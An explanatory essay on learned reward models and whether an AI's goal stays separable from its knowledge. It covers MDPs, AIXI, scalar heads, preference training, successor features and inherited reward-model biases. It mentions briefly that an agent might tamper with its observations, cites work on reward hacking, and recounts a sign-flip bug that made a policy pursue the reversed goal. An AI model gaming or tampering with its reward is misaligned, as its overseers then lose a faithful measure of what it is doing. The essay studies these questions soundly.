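# Learned reward models and whether an AI's goal is still a separate input

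## The goal as a separate input in formal models of agents

A learned reward model is a neural network that scores an AI system's behaviour. Developers train it on human or AI judgements because nobody knows how to write the scoring rule by hand. They then use its scores to train chatbots and other language models, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some planning programs contain a similar component. For example, MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learns to predict the reward a game will give.

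The standard formal models of a rational agent take two separate inputs, the agent's knowledge of the world and its goal, and a designer can change either one while holding the other fixed. If someone flips the sign of its score, a chess program that looks many moves ahead will play to lose about as competently as it played to win. Two ideas in the debate about AI risk depend on this separation. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A goal slot is a supposed part of an AI that holds its goal and that someone could refill without changing the rest. It is less obvious that the goal is still a separate input if a trained network computes it and learned to do so from much the same data that gave the system its knowledge.

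### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning studies systems that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the basic model in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is whatever learns and makes decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number as its reward and observes a new state.

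A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such an interaction with five items, $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$:

- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to what happens.
- $\gamma$, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

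"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include everything about the past that affects future states and rewards.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on, $r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$, and the agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible. The value function $v_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect when starting in $s$ and following $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

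$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\big]$$

$P$ and $R$ both appear on the right-hand side, so a value combines knowledge with the goal, which the reward function $R$ represents. A corridor with no reward in it can have a high value because it leads to reward elsewhere.

An example with three states shows that the two inputs can change independently. A robot starts in a hall, with a kitchen to the left and a study to the right, and the episode ends when it enters either room. Going left always works. The study door sticks, so an attempt to go right sometimes fails and leaves the robot in the hall to try again. If the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the door opens half the time and the study is worth 10, then the value $v$ of going right until the door opens satisfies $v = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times v$, which gives about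 9.1.

| Chance that the study door opens | Reward for kitchen | Reward for study | Value of going left | Value of going right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1.8 | left |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 9.1 | right |
| 0.02 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.7 | left |

Swapping the rewards while keeping $P$ fixed changes the best action between the top and middle rows. The bottom row has the same rewards as the middle one, but a change in $P$ makes the door worse, and the best action switches back.

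Engineers routinely rely on the goal being a separate input. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the reward for a control task as $r_\psi(s,a) = f(\psi, c_1, \dots, c_k)$, where the $c$'s are components such as task progress, control cost and smoothness, and $\psi$ specifies how to combine them. Changing $\psi$ changes the task without changing the physics of the environment.

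Psychologists use this separation to test whether behaviour is goal-directed. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe goals as mental states that combine flexibly with knowledge of the world, and they point to reward devaluation experiments, such as one in which an experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat stops running to the old place after very little training, researchers take this as evidence of a goal; otherwise they attribute the behaviour to habit. If the states are places, moving the water changes $R$ but not $P$. But if the goal is to relieve thirst, the goal is unchanged and the rat has learned a new fact about the water. So the modeller's choice of states and goal can determine which input the experiment varies.

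### What a reward can express

The reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits the hypothesis to Richard Sutton and Michael Littman. Much of the field takes it for granted, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it as one of the three dogmas.

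Taken literally, with a reward that depends only on the latest state and action, the hypothesis is too strong. As Abel and Ho recount the 2021 result, a designer can sort policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones in ways that no such reward function reproduces. A small example shows why. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms in turn, whatever it does, and goes left or right in each. The designer is content as long as it makes the same choice twice. For left-left to beat left-right, the reward in the second room must be higher for left. For right-right to beat right-left, the reward in that same room must be higher for right. No numbers do both. (A richer state that includes the robot's earlier choice would solve the problem.)

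Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal has to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four classical axioms of rational preference (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the gambles. A fifth axiom, about timing, is what makes it possible to break that utility into step-by-step rewards:

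$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with one extra step $t$ in front. In the undiscounted case, the fifth axiom means that an agent facing an even gamble between two histories does not care which of them has the extra step put before it, even if it much prefers one history to the other. Preferences have a reward function of this kind if and only if they meet all five axioms.

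Bowling and colleagues start from preferences that make no reference to the environment, and this starting point matters more than their axioms for separating goals from knowledge. The goal is defined first, as a ranking of possible histories, and the environment only limits which histories can happen. Bowling and colleagues also consider the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a different system does the learning. In that case, the designer may observe things that the learner does not.

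### Where the reward comes from

Sutton and Barto place the source of reward outside the agent, because they count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. Under this rule, a robot's motors and an animal's muscles belong to the environment, and so does whatever computes the reward, even if that computation happens inside the robot's or animal's body. They reason that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still find the task hard, just as a person can fully understand a Rubik's cube and fail to solve it.

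Sutton and Barto advise designers to keep knowledge about how to achieve a goal out of the reward. A chess program should get +1 for winning and nothing for capturing pieces, since otherwise it might learn to capture pieces at the cost of the game. Hints about how to win belong in the initial policy or the initial value function. The reward function then contains almost no knowledge, which works well for chess because a few lines of code are enough to check who has won, but nobody has a similarly short program for checking whether an answer to a medical question is good.

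### How AIXI treats reward

In the robot example the designer wrote down $P$ and $R$. An agent usually has to learn them, and the cleanest theoretical account of how is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. No computer can run it exactly, though approximations exist. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in one line, which is easier to follow as two. Let $x_i$ stand for the percept at step $i$, a pair made up of an observation $o_i$ and a reward $r_i$. The first line gives a weight $W$ to every possible sequence of percepts:

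$$W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and prints out what the agent would perceive. The sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the whole sequence of percepts, and it gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so that shorter programs count for more. The second line uses these weights to choose the action at step $k$:

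$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, W(x_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})$$

The bracket is the total reward from now until the agent's life ends at step $m$. In the alternating sums and maxima, each sum averages over what the agent might perceive at that step, and each maximum picks the best action in reply.

The environment supplies both the observation and the reward in every percept, but neither line contains a reward function. The same program $q$ predicts both the observations and the rewards, and AIXI drops it if it gets either wrong. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the true dynamics and the true reward function as both unknown to AIXI, which considers every computable hypothesis about each and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in.

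AIXI's preference for short programs affects its behaviour. Suppose AIXI has received a reward every time it put a red ball in a box. Two programs match every percept so far, but one gives rewards for red objects and the other for balls. If the "red" program is ten bits shorter, it has 1,024 times the weight. Offered a red cube or a green ball, AIXI will choose the cube, whatever the person giving the rewards intended. Its estimate of what is rewarded is learned, and depends on the same preference for short programs as its estimate of where the ball will roll.

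*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a newer variant that replaces the mixture of environments with a mixture of programs that predict returns directly. This agent combines its forecasts of what will happen and of what it will be worth into one number.

### Utility as a parameter

Other theorists make the goal a separate input. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, writes an agent as $\Pi(\rho, u, w, A, O)$, where $\rho$ is its beliefs about which environment it is in, $u$ is a utility function that gives every history a number between 0 and 1, $w$ is the discounting, and $A$ and $O$ are the possible actions and observations. Someone has to supply $u$ before the agent first acts, and experience never revises it. An ordinary reward-driven agent is the special case in which $u$ returns the latest reward, and for AIXI, $\rho$ is the mixture of programs. For a goal-seeking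 agent, $u$ equals 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

Even in this notation, the utility function can depend on the agent's beliefs. For example, Hibbard takes several agents from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, including a knowledge-seeking one with $u(h) = -\rho(h)$, which favours histories that it considers improbable.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, similarly replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, so the environment needs to send only observations. Part of their motive is safety. They write that for AI alignment "we may desire a modular and user-specifiable utility function". However, some utility functions don't work. Suppose the utility of first pressing a button at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$, and never pressing it is worth nothing. Waiting one more step before pressing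 is then always better, so no best policy exists. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future cannot change the utility much.

### Neural networks and what they store

So far $P$, $R$, $\rho$ and $u$ have been mathematical functions, and it has not mattered where a machine stores them. In modern systems, neural networks compute them. A neural network performs a long series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before. The numbers that govern these steps are the network's parameters, or weights, and a large network has billions. Training means repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring its error, and adjusting every parameter slightly to reduce that error.

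Each layer between input and output turns what it receives into a new list of numbers, called a representation of the input. After training, inputs that call for similar treatment tend to have similar representations, so a later layer often needs very little further computation.

A language model is a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. In pretraining, its first and longest phase of training, it makes that prediction over an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. To predict well, it has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how people argue and what they approve of. Fine-tuning continues the training from the pretrained parameters and may adjust all or only some of them. It uses a smaller and more specific set of examples, sometimes with a different output attached to the network. Nothing in the network labels one parameter as a fact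 and another as a preference.

### Three things "independent" can mean

People who call an agent's goal independent of its knowledge may mean any of three things. *Separate source* means that the goal comes from outside the system that pursues it. *Separate storage* means that the goal and the knowledge are held in different parameters. *Separate variation* means that either one can change while the other stays the same. All three hold in the robot example, which makes them easy to treat as one property.

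AIXI receives its reward from a separate source, the environment, but whatever it has learned about reward is stored in the same programs as everything else it has learned.

A designer can also change the rewards independently of the transition probabilities when one function stores both. Sutton and Barto usually describe an MDP with a single function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, the joint probability of the next state and the reward. Summing over the rewards gives $P$, and averaging over them gives $R$. The designer can change the reward values in $p$, and therefore $R$, while leaving $P$ the same.

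For separate storage without separate variation, the main proposal in Hibbard's paper will serve. He wants utility to depend on the actual state of the world and not on raw observations, which an agent might tamper with. But the agent has to learn its model of the world, so the designer can only write specifications in advance, for instance a person's name, description and photograph, and the agent must match these to something in the model it ends up with. The utility of a history is then

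$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

where $q_0$ is the learned model and $z$ a possible sequence of its internal states. The specifications stay in their own place and never change. The utility of one and the same history can still change whenever $q_0$ does, and if nothing in the model matches the photograph, the agent has no working goal at all.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, doubt that the goals of animals and people vary separately from their descriptions of the world. Reinforcement learning defines states first and then attaches rewards to them, but they argue that the goal helps determine what the states are. Someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the crossing and the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to represent which cars are available taxis. A new goal would then bring a new description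 of the world. Their theory still keeps part of the separation, because it assumes a fixed model of the environment for predicting observations, and the goal only governs how the agent groups the experiences this model predicts.

All three meanings of "separate" need to be checked for reward models built on language models, rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities, and MuZero's reward predictor. For example, a reward model may have a separate source, because it learns from labels that people supplied, but still share most of its parameters with a network that had already learned about the world.

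## How a reward model is built on top of a language model

The first neural reward models did not involve language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the game score or any other hand-written reward. People watched two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. One neural network learned to predict these choices, and a second network, the policy, learned by trial and error to act in ways that the first one scored highly. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The reward network had no earlier training, so it learned everything about backflips from the clips and the choices.

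A reward model that scores summaries of news articles must first be able to process English, which it can't learn from a few thousand human choices. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues therefore started their reward model from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, because a reward model for text "needs to understand language". In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues did the same with a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 when they built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The design has hardly changed, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still describes it as the standard architecture.

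### The scalar head

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the network, known as the backbone, turns the text up to each token into a representation $h$ of $D$ numbers. The last layer, the unembedding, turns $h$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determines how likely that token is to come next. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, $D$ is 1,280 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the unembedding is a table of about 64 million numbers.

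To make a reward model, developers remove the unembedding and replace it with a single list $w$ of $D$ numbers, the scalar head. The reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is then

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_Dh_D$$

In the usual design $h(x,y)$ is the representation at the last token of the response. The representation at any token depends only on the text up to that point, so the last one is the only one that depends on the whole response. (Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), specifies the last real token, because software often pads short texts with meaningless ones.)

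For GPT-2, the head has 1,280 numbers, about one for every 600,000 parameters in the full model. It outputs a single score, $w \cdot h$, instead of a score for each token in the vocabulary. Existing tools for inspecting language models track the scores of particular tokens, whereas *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, has only this one score to track.

Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call this type of reward model discriminative. They distinguish it from generative reward models, which write a verdict as text, and from implicit rewards, which are calculated from the probabilities a language model gives to a response and need no head.

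### Training on preference pairs

The head starts out with random numbers, so at first the rewards mean nothing. Developers could ask people to grade each response, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to grade consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt, which gives 6 to 36 preference pairs per ranking.

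To learn from a pair, the reward model needs a rule that connects two rewards to a choice. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y^+$ to response $y^-$ as

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one unit raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three units raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one will beat the other.

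The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model assigned to the choice people made. The loss is about 0.05 if the chosen response scores three units higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores three units lower. Training adjusts $w$, and usually every parameter of the backbone, to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

The resulting predictions are about as accurate as disagreement among labellers allows. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

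### How little the labels specify

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards for two responses to the same prompt. Adding five to the reward of every response to one prompt, and subtracting two from the reward of every response to another, would not change the loss. Developers therefore set the general level of the rewards by hand. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the rewards so that answers written by their labellers scored zero on average.

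The labels therefore don't determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to a different prompt. Even so, trained reward models score answers to different prompts in a surprisingly regular way. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from five chat models and averaged the rewards. They then predicted each average from the prompt alone, using a linear formula applied to a representation from an unrelated network. For one reward model, the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variance, depending on which chat model wrote the responses. Since the loss doesn't require this pattern, Hasanaliyev and colleagues expect it to come from the pretrained language model inside the reward model. They also mention that refusals to answer may get low rewards whatever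 the prompt, which could explain the pattern instead, but they have not tested which explanation is right.

By a rough calculation, the labels contain far too little information to determine a reward model's parameters on their own. A label that picks one of two responses carries at most one bit, so the labels in a data set of 77,000 preference pairs carry at most 77,000 bits, or 9.6 kilobytes, about as much as 1,600 words of plain text. The parameters of GPT-2, at two bytes each, take up about 1.5 gigabytes.

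Each real label carries less than one bit because people disagree. Suppose all labellers try to report the same correct ranking and make mistakes independently and at the same rate. If two of them agree 73% of the time, each label is correct about 84% of the time and carries about 0.36 bits about the correct ranking. The 77,000 labels then together contain 3.5 kilobytes of information about it.

Such small amounts of information can still change behaviour a lot. Ziegler and colleagues used only 5,000 labels for one of their tasks, which was to continue a story in a cheerful tone or with vivid physical description. Each label recorded which of four continuations was best, so it carried at most two bits, and all the labels together carried at most 1.25 kilobytes. People preferred the resulting model's output to the original GPT-2 model's at least 86% of the time.

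The calculation counts only the labels. The texts of the responses also matter, since a pair of answers that differ only in politeness can teach a reward model only about politeness. A low count does not mean that the labels have little influence, since one extra bit telling the developer to reverse every label would reverse the goal. But 77,000 bits can select only one of at most $2^{77{,}000}$ reward functions, and the labels do not affect which functions are available to select. The architecture, the training procedure, the compared texts and above all the base model determine that, along with the rewards for responses that nobody labelled.

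### How one label changes the reward of an unseen response

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived an equation for how this happens. They assume that the base model stays fixed and that training changes only the head. Let $h^+$ and $h^-$ be the representations of the chosen and the rejected response in one training pair. The loss for this pair is

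$$\ell(w) = -\ln \sigma\big(w \cdot (h^+ - h^-)\big)$$

The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

$$\nabla_w\,\ell = -g\,(h^+ - h^-), \qquad g = \sigma(r^- - r^+)$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is close to 1 when the model is confidently wrong and close to 0 when it is confidently right. A training step moves $w$ a small distance $\eta$ (the learning rate) times the gradient in the opposite direction, so the new head is $w + \eta g\,(h^+ - h^-)$. The reward of any other response, with representation $h^*$, therefore changes by

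$$\Delta r^* = \eta g \; h^* \cdot (h^+ - h^-)$$

The reward of an unseen response rises if its representation aligns more closely with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one. The wording of the unseen response affects its reward only through this representation.

For a concrete case, suppose that the prompt asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol. People preferred a clear warning to a cheerful reassurance. Let the representations have just two numbers, with the warning at $h^+ = (1, 0)$ and the reassurance at $h^- = (0, 1)$. The difference is $(1, -1)$. Now take a response that nobody has labelled, which gives the same warning in a chattier style. One base model places it at $(0.9, 0.1)$, close to the original warning. With $\eta g$ as the unit, its reward changes by

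$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = +0.8$$

A different base model places the two labelled responses at the same points as before but is more sensitive to tone, and it places the chatty warning at $(0.3, 0.6)$. The change is now

$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.6 \times (-1) = -0.3$$

The same label raised the chatty warning's reward in one reward model and lowered it in the other. A policy trained on the first model would give such warnings more often, and one trained on the second would give them less often. The two policies would end up with different goals even though the people who supplied the label did nothing differently.

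Adding up all the training steps gives a formula for the finished reward model. If $w_0$ is the random head at the start and the training pairs are numbered $i = 1, 2, \dots$, the reward of any response is

$$r^* = w_0 \cdot h^* + \sum_i \alpha_i \; h^* \cdot (h_i^+ - h_i^-)$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is positive and is larger for pairs that were harder to fit. Each label determines which of a pair's two representations gets the plus sign. The base model produces those representations, so it determines which unseen responses each label affects and how strongly.

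Developers usually train the backbone too, which changes the representations during training. Razin and colleagues show that this adds terms to the equation that depend on the details of the network and are hard to interpret. In their experiments comparing this kind of reward model with implicit rewards, they trained all the parameters, and the results still matched what they expected from the simple equation.

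They also checked how often real models misplace a paraphrase. In an easy task, the chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Paraphrases fell on the correct side about 97% of the time in language models that had only been pretrained, and every time in models also trained to follow instructions. Mistakes like the one with the chatty warning should therefore be rare when the contrast is as plain as yes versus no. Many preferences that developers care about, such as honest answers over flattering ones, involve responses that are harder to tell apart.

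### Keeping the goal in the head

The same construction also gives the strongest argument for treating the goal as a separate part. If developers freeze the base model and train only the head, everything learned from the labels is stored in $w$, and all the knowledge stays in the base model. Replacing $w$ with $-w$ would reverse every preference without changing that knowledge. In this kind of reward model, the goal is stored separately from the knowledge and can be varied separately.

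Such models work reasonably well, and Razin and colleagues cite a competitive one with a frozen backbone. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also froze a range of models, and trained a small linear classifier on each model's representations to detect six qualities of a response, such as harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. On the easier version of the test, the classifier was right 75.2% of the time on average for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with no scalar head. For two reward models from the same Llama family, the averages were 77.9% and 79.6%. Most of what a head needs for judging these qualities was therefore already in the chat model. The averages somewhat overstate how well all of the models did, however. The classifiers for five quite different reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that they gave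 the more common answer every time.

Several designs put more than one head on the same backbone. *MOSLIM* (2025) replaces the single score with several heads that each grade one quality, such as helpfulness. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating good research questions, each head is a small network, and the final score is the sum of their grades. Zhong and colleagues describe a reward model with an extra layer that adjusts the weight of each objective to suit the task. Users can alter the trade-off between qualities by changing how the grades are combined, without changing the rest of the model.

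The weights can also belong to a person. In most reward models, one reward function has to serve everybody, so if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer the other, the minority loses every time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead write the reward for person $p$ as

$$r_p(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot w_p$$

The reward features $\phi$ are the same for everyone, and $w_p$ measures how much person $p$ cares about each. The training procedure first learns $\phi$ from many people's comparisons, each labeled with the person who made it. It then freezes $\phi$, so fitting $w_p$ for a new person is a small statistical problem with a single best solution.

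To test this, Barreto and colleagues created 8,192 artificial users, each of whom either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. They built the reward model on Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, and tested it on 500 users not included in its training. After ten comparisons from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time, and 30 comparisons were enough for it to adapt well. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two much larger language models given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. The experiment shows that a few numbers applied to fixed features can represent a new goal, although the artificial users had more regular preferences than real people do.

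The policy is also usually a separate network from the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues started both from the same GPT-2 weights but trained them as separate copies. They tried several times to use one network for both and failed because they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but two million training episodes for the policy. In some runs, they also replaced the reward model 19 times while the policy kept learning, training each replacement from a new, randomly initialized head.

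A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code then reversed the goal. It flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty meant to keep the policy's writing close to ordinary text. The labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. It still wrote fluent English while pursuing the opposite goal, much as a chess program can play to lose. The researchers note, however, that flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish.

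### Successor features

Reinforcement learning has a more thorough version of the same idea, which separates the goal from predictions about the future as well. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, again assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$, where $\phi$ now describes one step in an environment. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Since $w$ is the same at every step, it can move outside the sum:

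$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i+1} \cdot w\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i} \gamma^i \phi_{t+i+1}\Big] \cdot w = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$$

The numbers in $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the successor features. They predict how much of each feature the agent will encounter but contain no information about which features are good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the idea to Peter Dayan's 1993 work.

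For the robot in the hall, let the first feature be 1 when the robot enters the kitchen and the second be 1 when it enters the study. Going left has successor features $(1, 0)$. Going right until the sticking door opens has $(0, 0.91)$ if the door opens half the time. With rewards $w = (10, 2)$ for the two rooms, the values are 10 and 1.8, as before. Swapping the rewards gives 2 and 9.1, and the robot doesn't have to relearn anything about the door. If the door opens only 2% of the time, the successor features for going right fall to $(0, 0.17)$, while $w$ stays the same.

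Barreto and colleagues compare changing $w$ to an animal becoming thirsty instead of hungry. The animal still knows where to find food and water, and only the importance of each has changed.

Even with this separation, successor features belong to a particular policy. After the goal changes, they give the values only of policies the agent already has, which may all be poor for the new goal. Barreto and colleagues prove that an agent can do at least as well as the best of its old policies if, at each step, it picks the action with the highest value under any of them. Finding the best policy for the new goal may still take more learning.

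### What a head cannot express

A head can give a feature positive, negative or zero weight, but it can only use the features the base model provides. If the base model gives two responses the same representation, then $w \cdot h$ is the same for both, whatever $w$ is. For example, two answers might each cite a scientific paper, one real and one invented. If the base model represents both citations in the same way, no head can score the real one higher, however many labels it is trained on.

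A linear head also fails when the value of one feature depends on another, unless the combination is itself a feature. The robot that should make the same choice in two rooms is again an example. If the features record only whether it went left in each room, no weights on them can score both left-left and right-right above the mixed choices. Adding a third feature for "same choice twice" would solve the problem.

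Barreto and colleagues point out in their paper on successor features that the linear form can represent any reward in principle, because one of the features could be the reward itself. But the features would then define the goal, and changing $w$ could only change how much weight the agent gives it. According to *Successor Feature Representations* (2021), the linear form does restrict which goals an agent can have if the features are fixed in advance.

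The experiment with artificial users showed this limit. As a comparison, Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained on the same data without any record of who made each choice, and refitted only its last layer to each new user. The refitted model did no better than the original. They conclude that features learned from pooled preferences don't capture how people differ. No values in the last layer could recover distinctions that the features had left out.

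Training the backbone along with the head gets around the limit, because the network can develop features that it lacked. In the tests by Huo and colleagues, the linear classifier detected harmful responses 80.4% of the time with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 86.5% and 90.9% of the time with the two reward models from the same family. But training the backbone on preference labels also changes the parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so the goal is no longer stored separately from that knowledge.

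## What a reward model takes over from its base model

According to the equation Razin and colleagues derived, the base model determines which unseen responses each label affects and whether their rewards rise or fall. If this matters in practice, reward models built on different language models should have consistently different preferences, even when trained on the same labels.

### Scoring every one-word answer

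A reward model outputs only a number, so researchers who want to know what it favours have to give it answers to score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten open reward models and had each one score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary was about 128,000 tokens for models that started from Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those that started from Google's Gemma 2. The ten models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models.

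Two of the ten reward models came from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data but started one from Gemma 2 and the other from Llama 3.2. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE" and scored "wonder" and "hope" nearly as high. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of computer code.

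Both reward models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that this comes from the preference data, where such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses. A pattern that appears with both base models is more likely to come from the labels than one that appears with only one.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later reported that the choice of base model, on its own, explained about 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked the tokens. In Christian and colleagues' 2025 analysis, leaderboard position predicted the similarities much better, and the base model added little beyond position (a coefficient of 0.05, against 0.69 for position). Ten models are too few to separate the two effects. The three highest-ranked all used the largest Gemma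 2 and the next six all used versions of Llama 3, so neighbours on the leaderboard usually shared a base model.

The 2025 paper also reports a sign of inheritance unrelated to values. Reward models tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. The effect remained in eight of the ten models when the question was about the worst thing ever and the analysis controlled for how positive each word is. These checks matter because positive words are more common in English, which could explain the effect when the question asks for the best thing. Christian and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from the base model, because predicting common words is useful in a language model but should be irrelevant to judging answers. Preference data could also contribute, if people tend to prefer answers in plain words.

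Reward models' rankings also resemble one another more than they resemble people's. Christian and colleagues compared them with rankings from a website where 12,515 users had chosen between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. The rank correlation averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the users. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it around 320th on average, and half of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that reward models share assumptions learned from text.

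### Agency and communion

In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues measured the contrast between "freedom" and "love" using two categories from psychology. Psychologists have long sorted human concerns into agency, which is about achieving one's own goals, and communion, which is about relationships with others. They have compiled dictionaries of words for each, with "success" and "skills" under agency and "friends" and "relationships" under communion. Christian and colleagues had the same ten reward models score 263 such words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

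When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that merely favoured the word "success" would have favoured it in reply to either question. The averages for the two families differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$), which psychologists would call a medium-sized effect.

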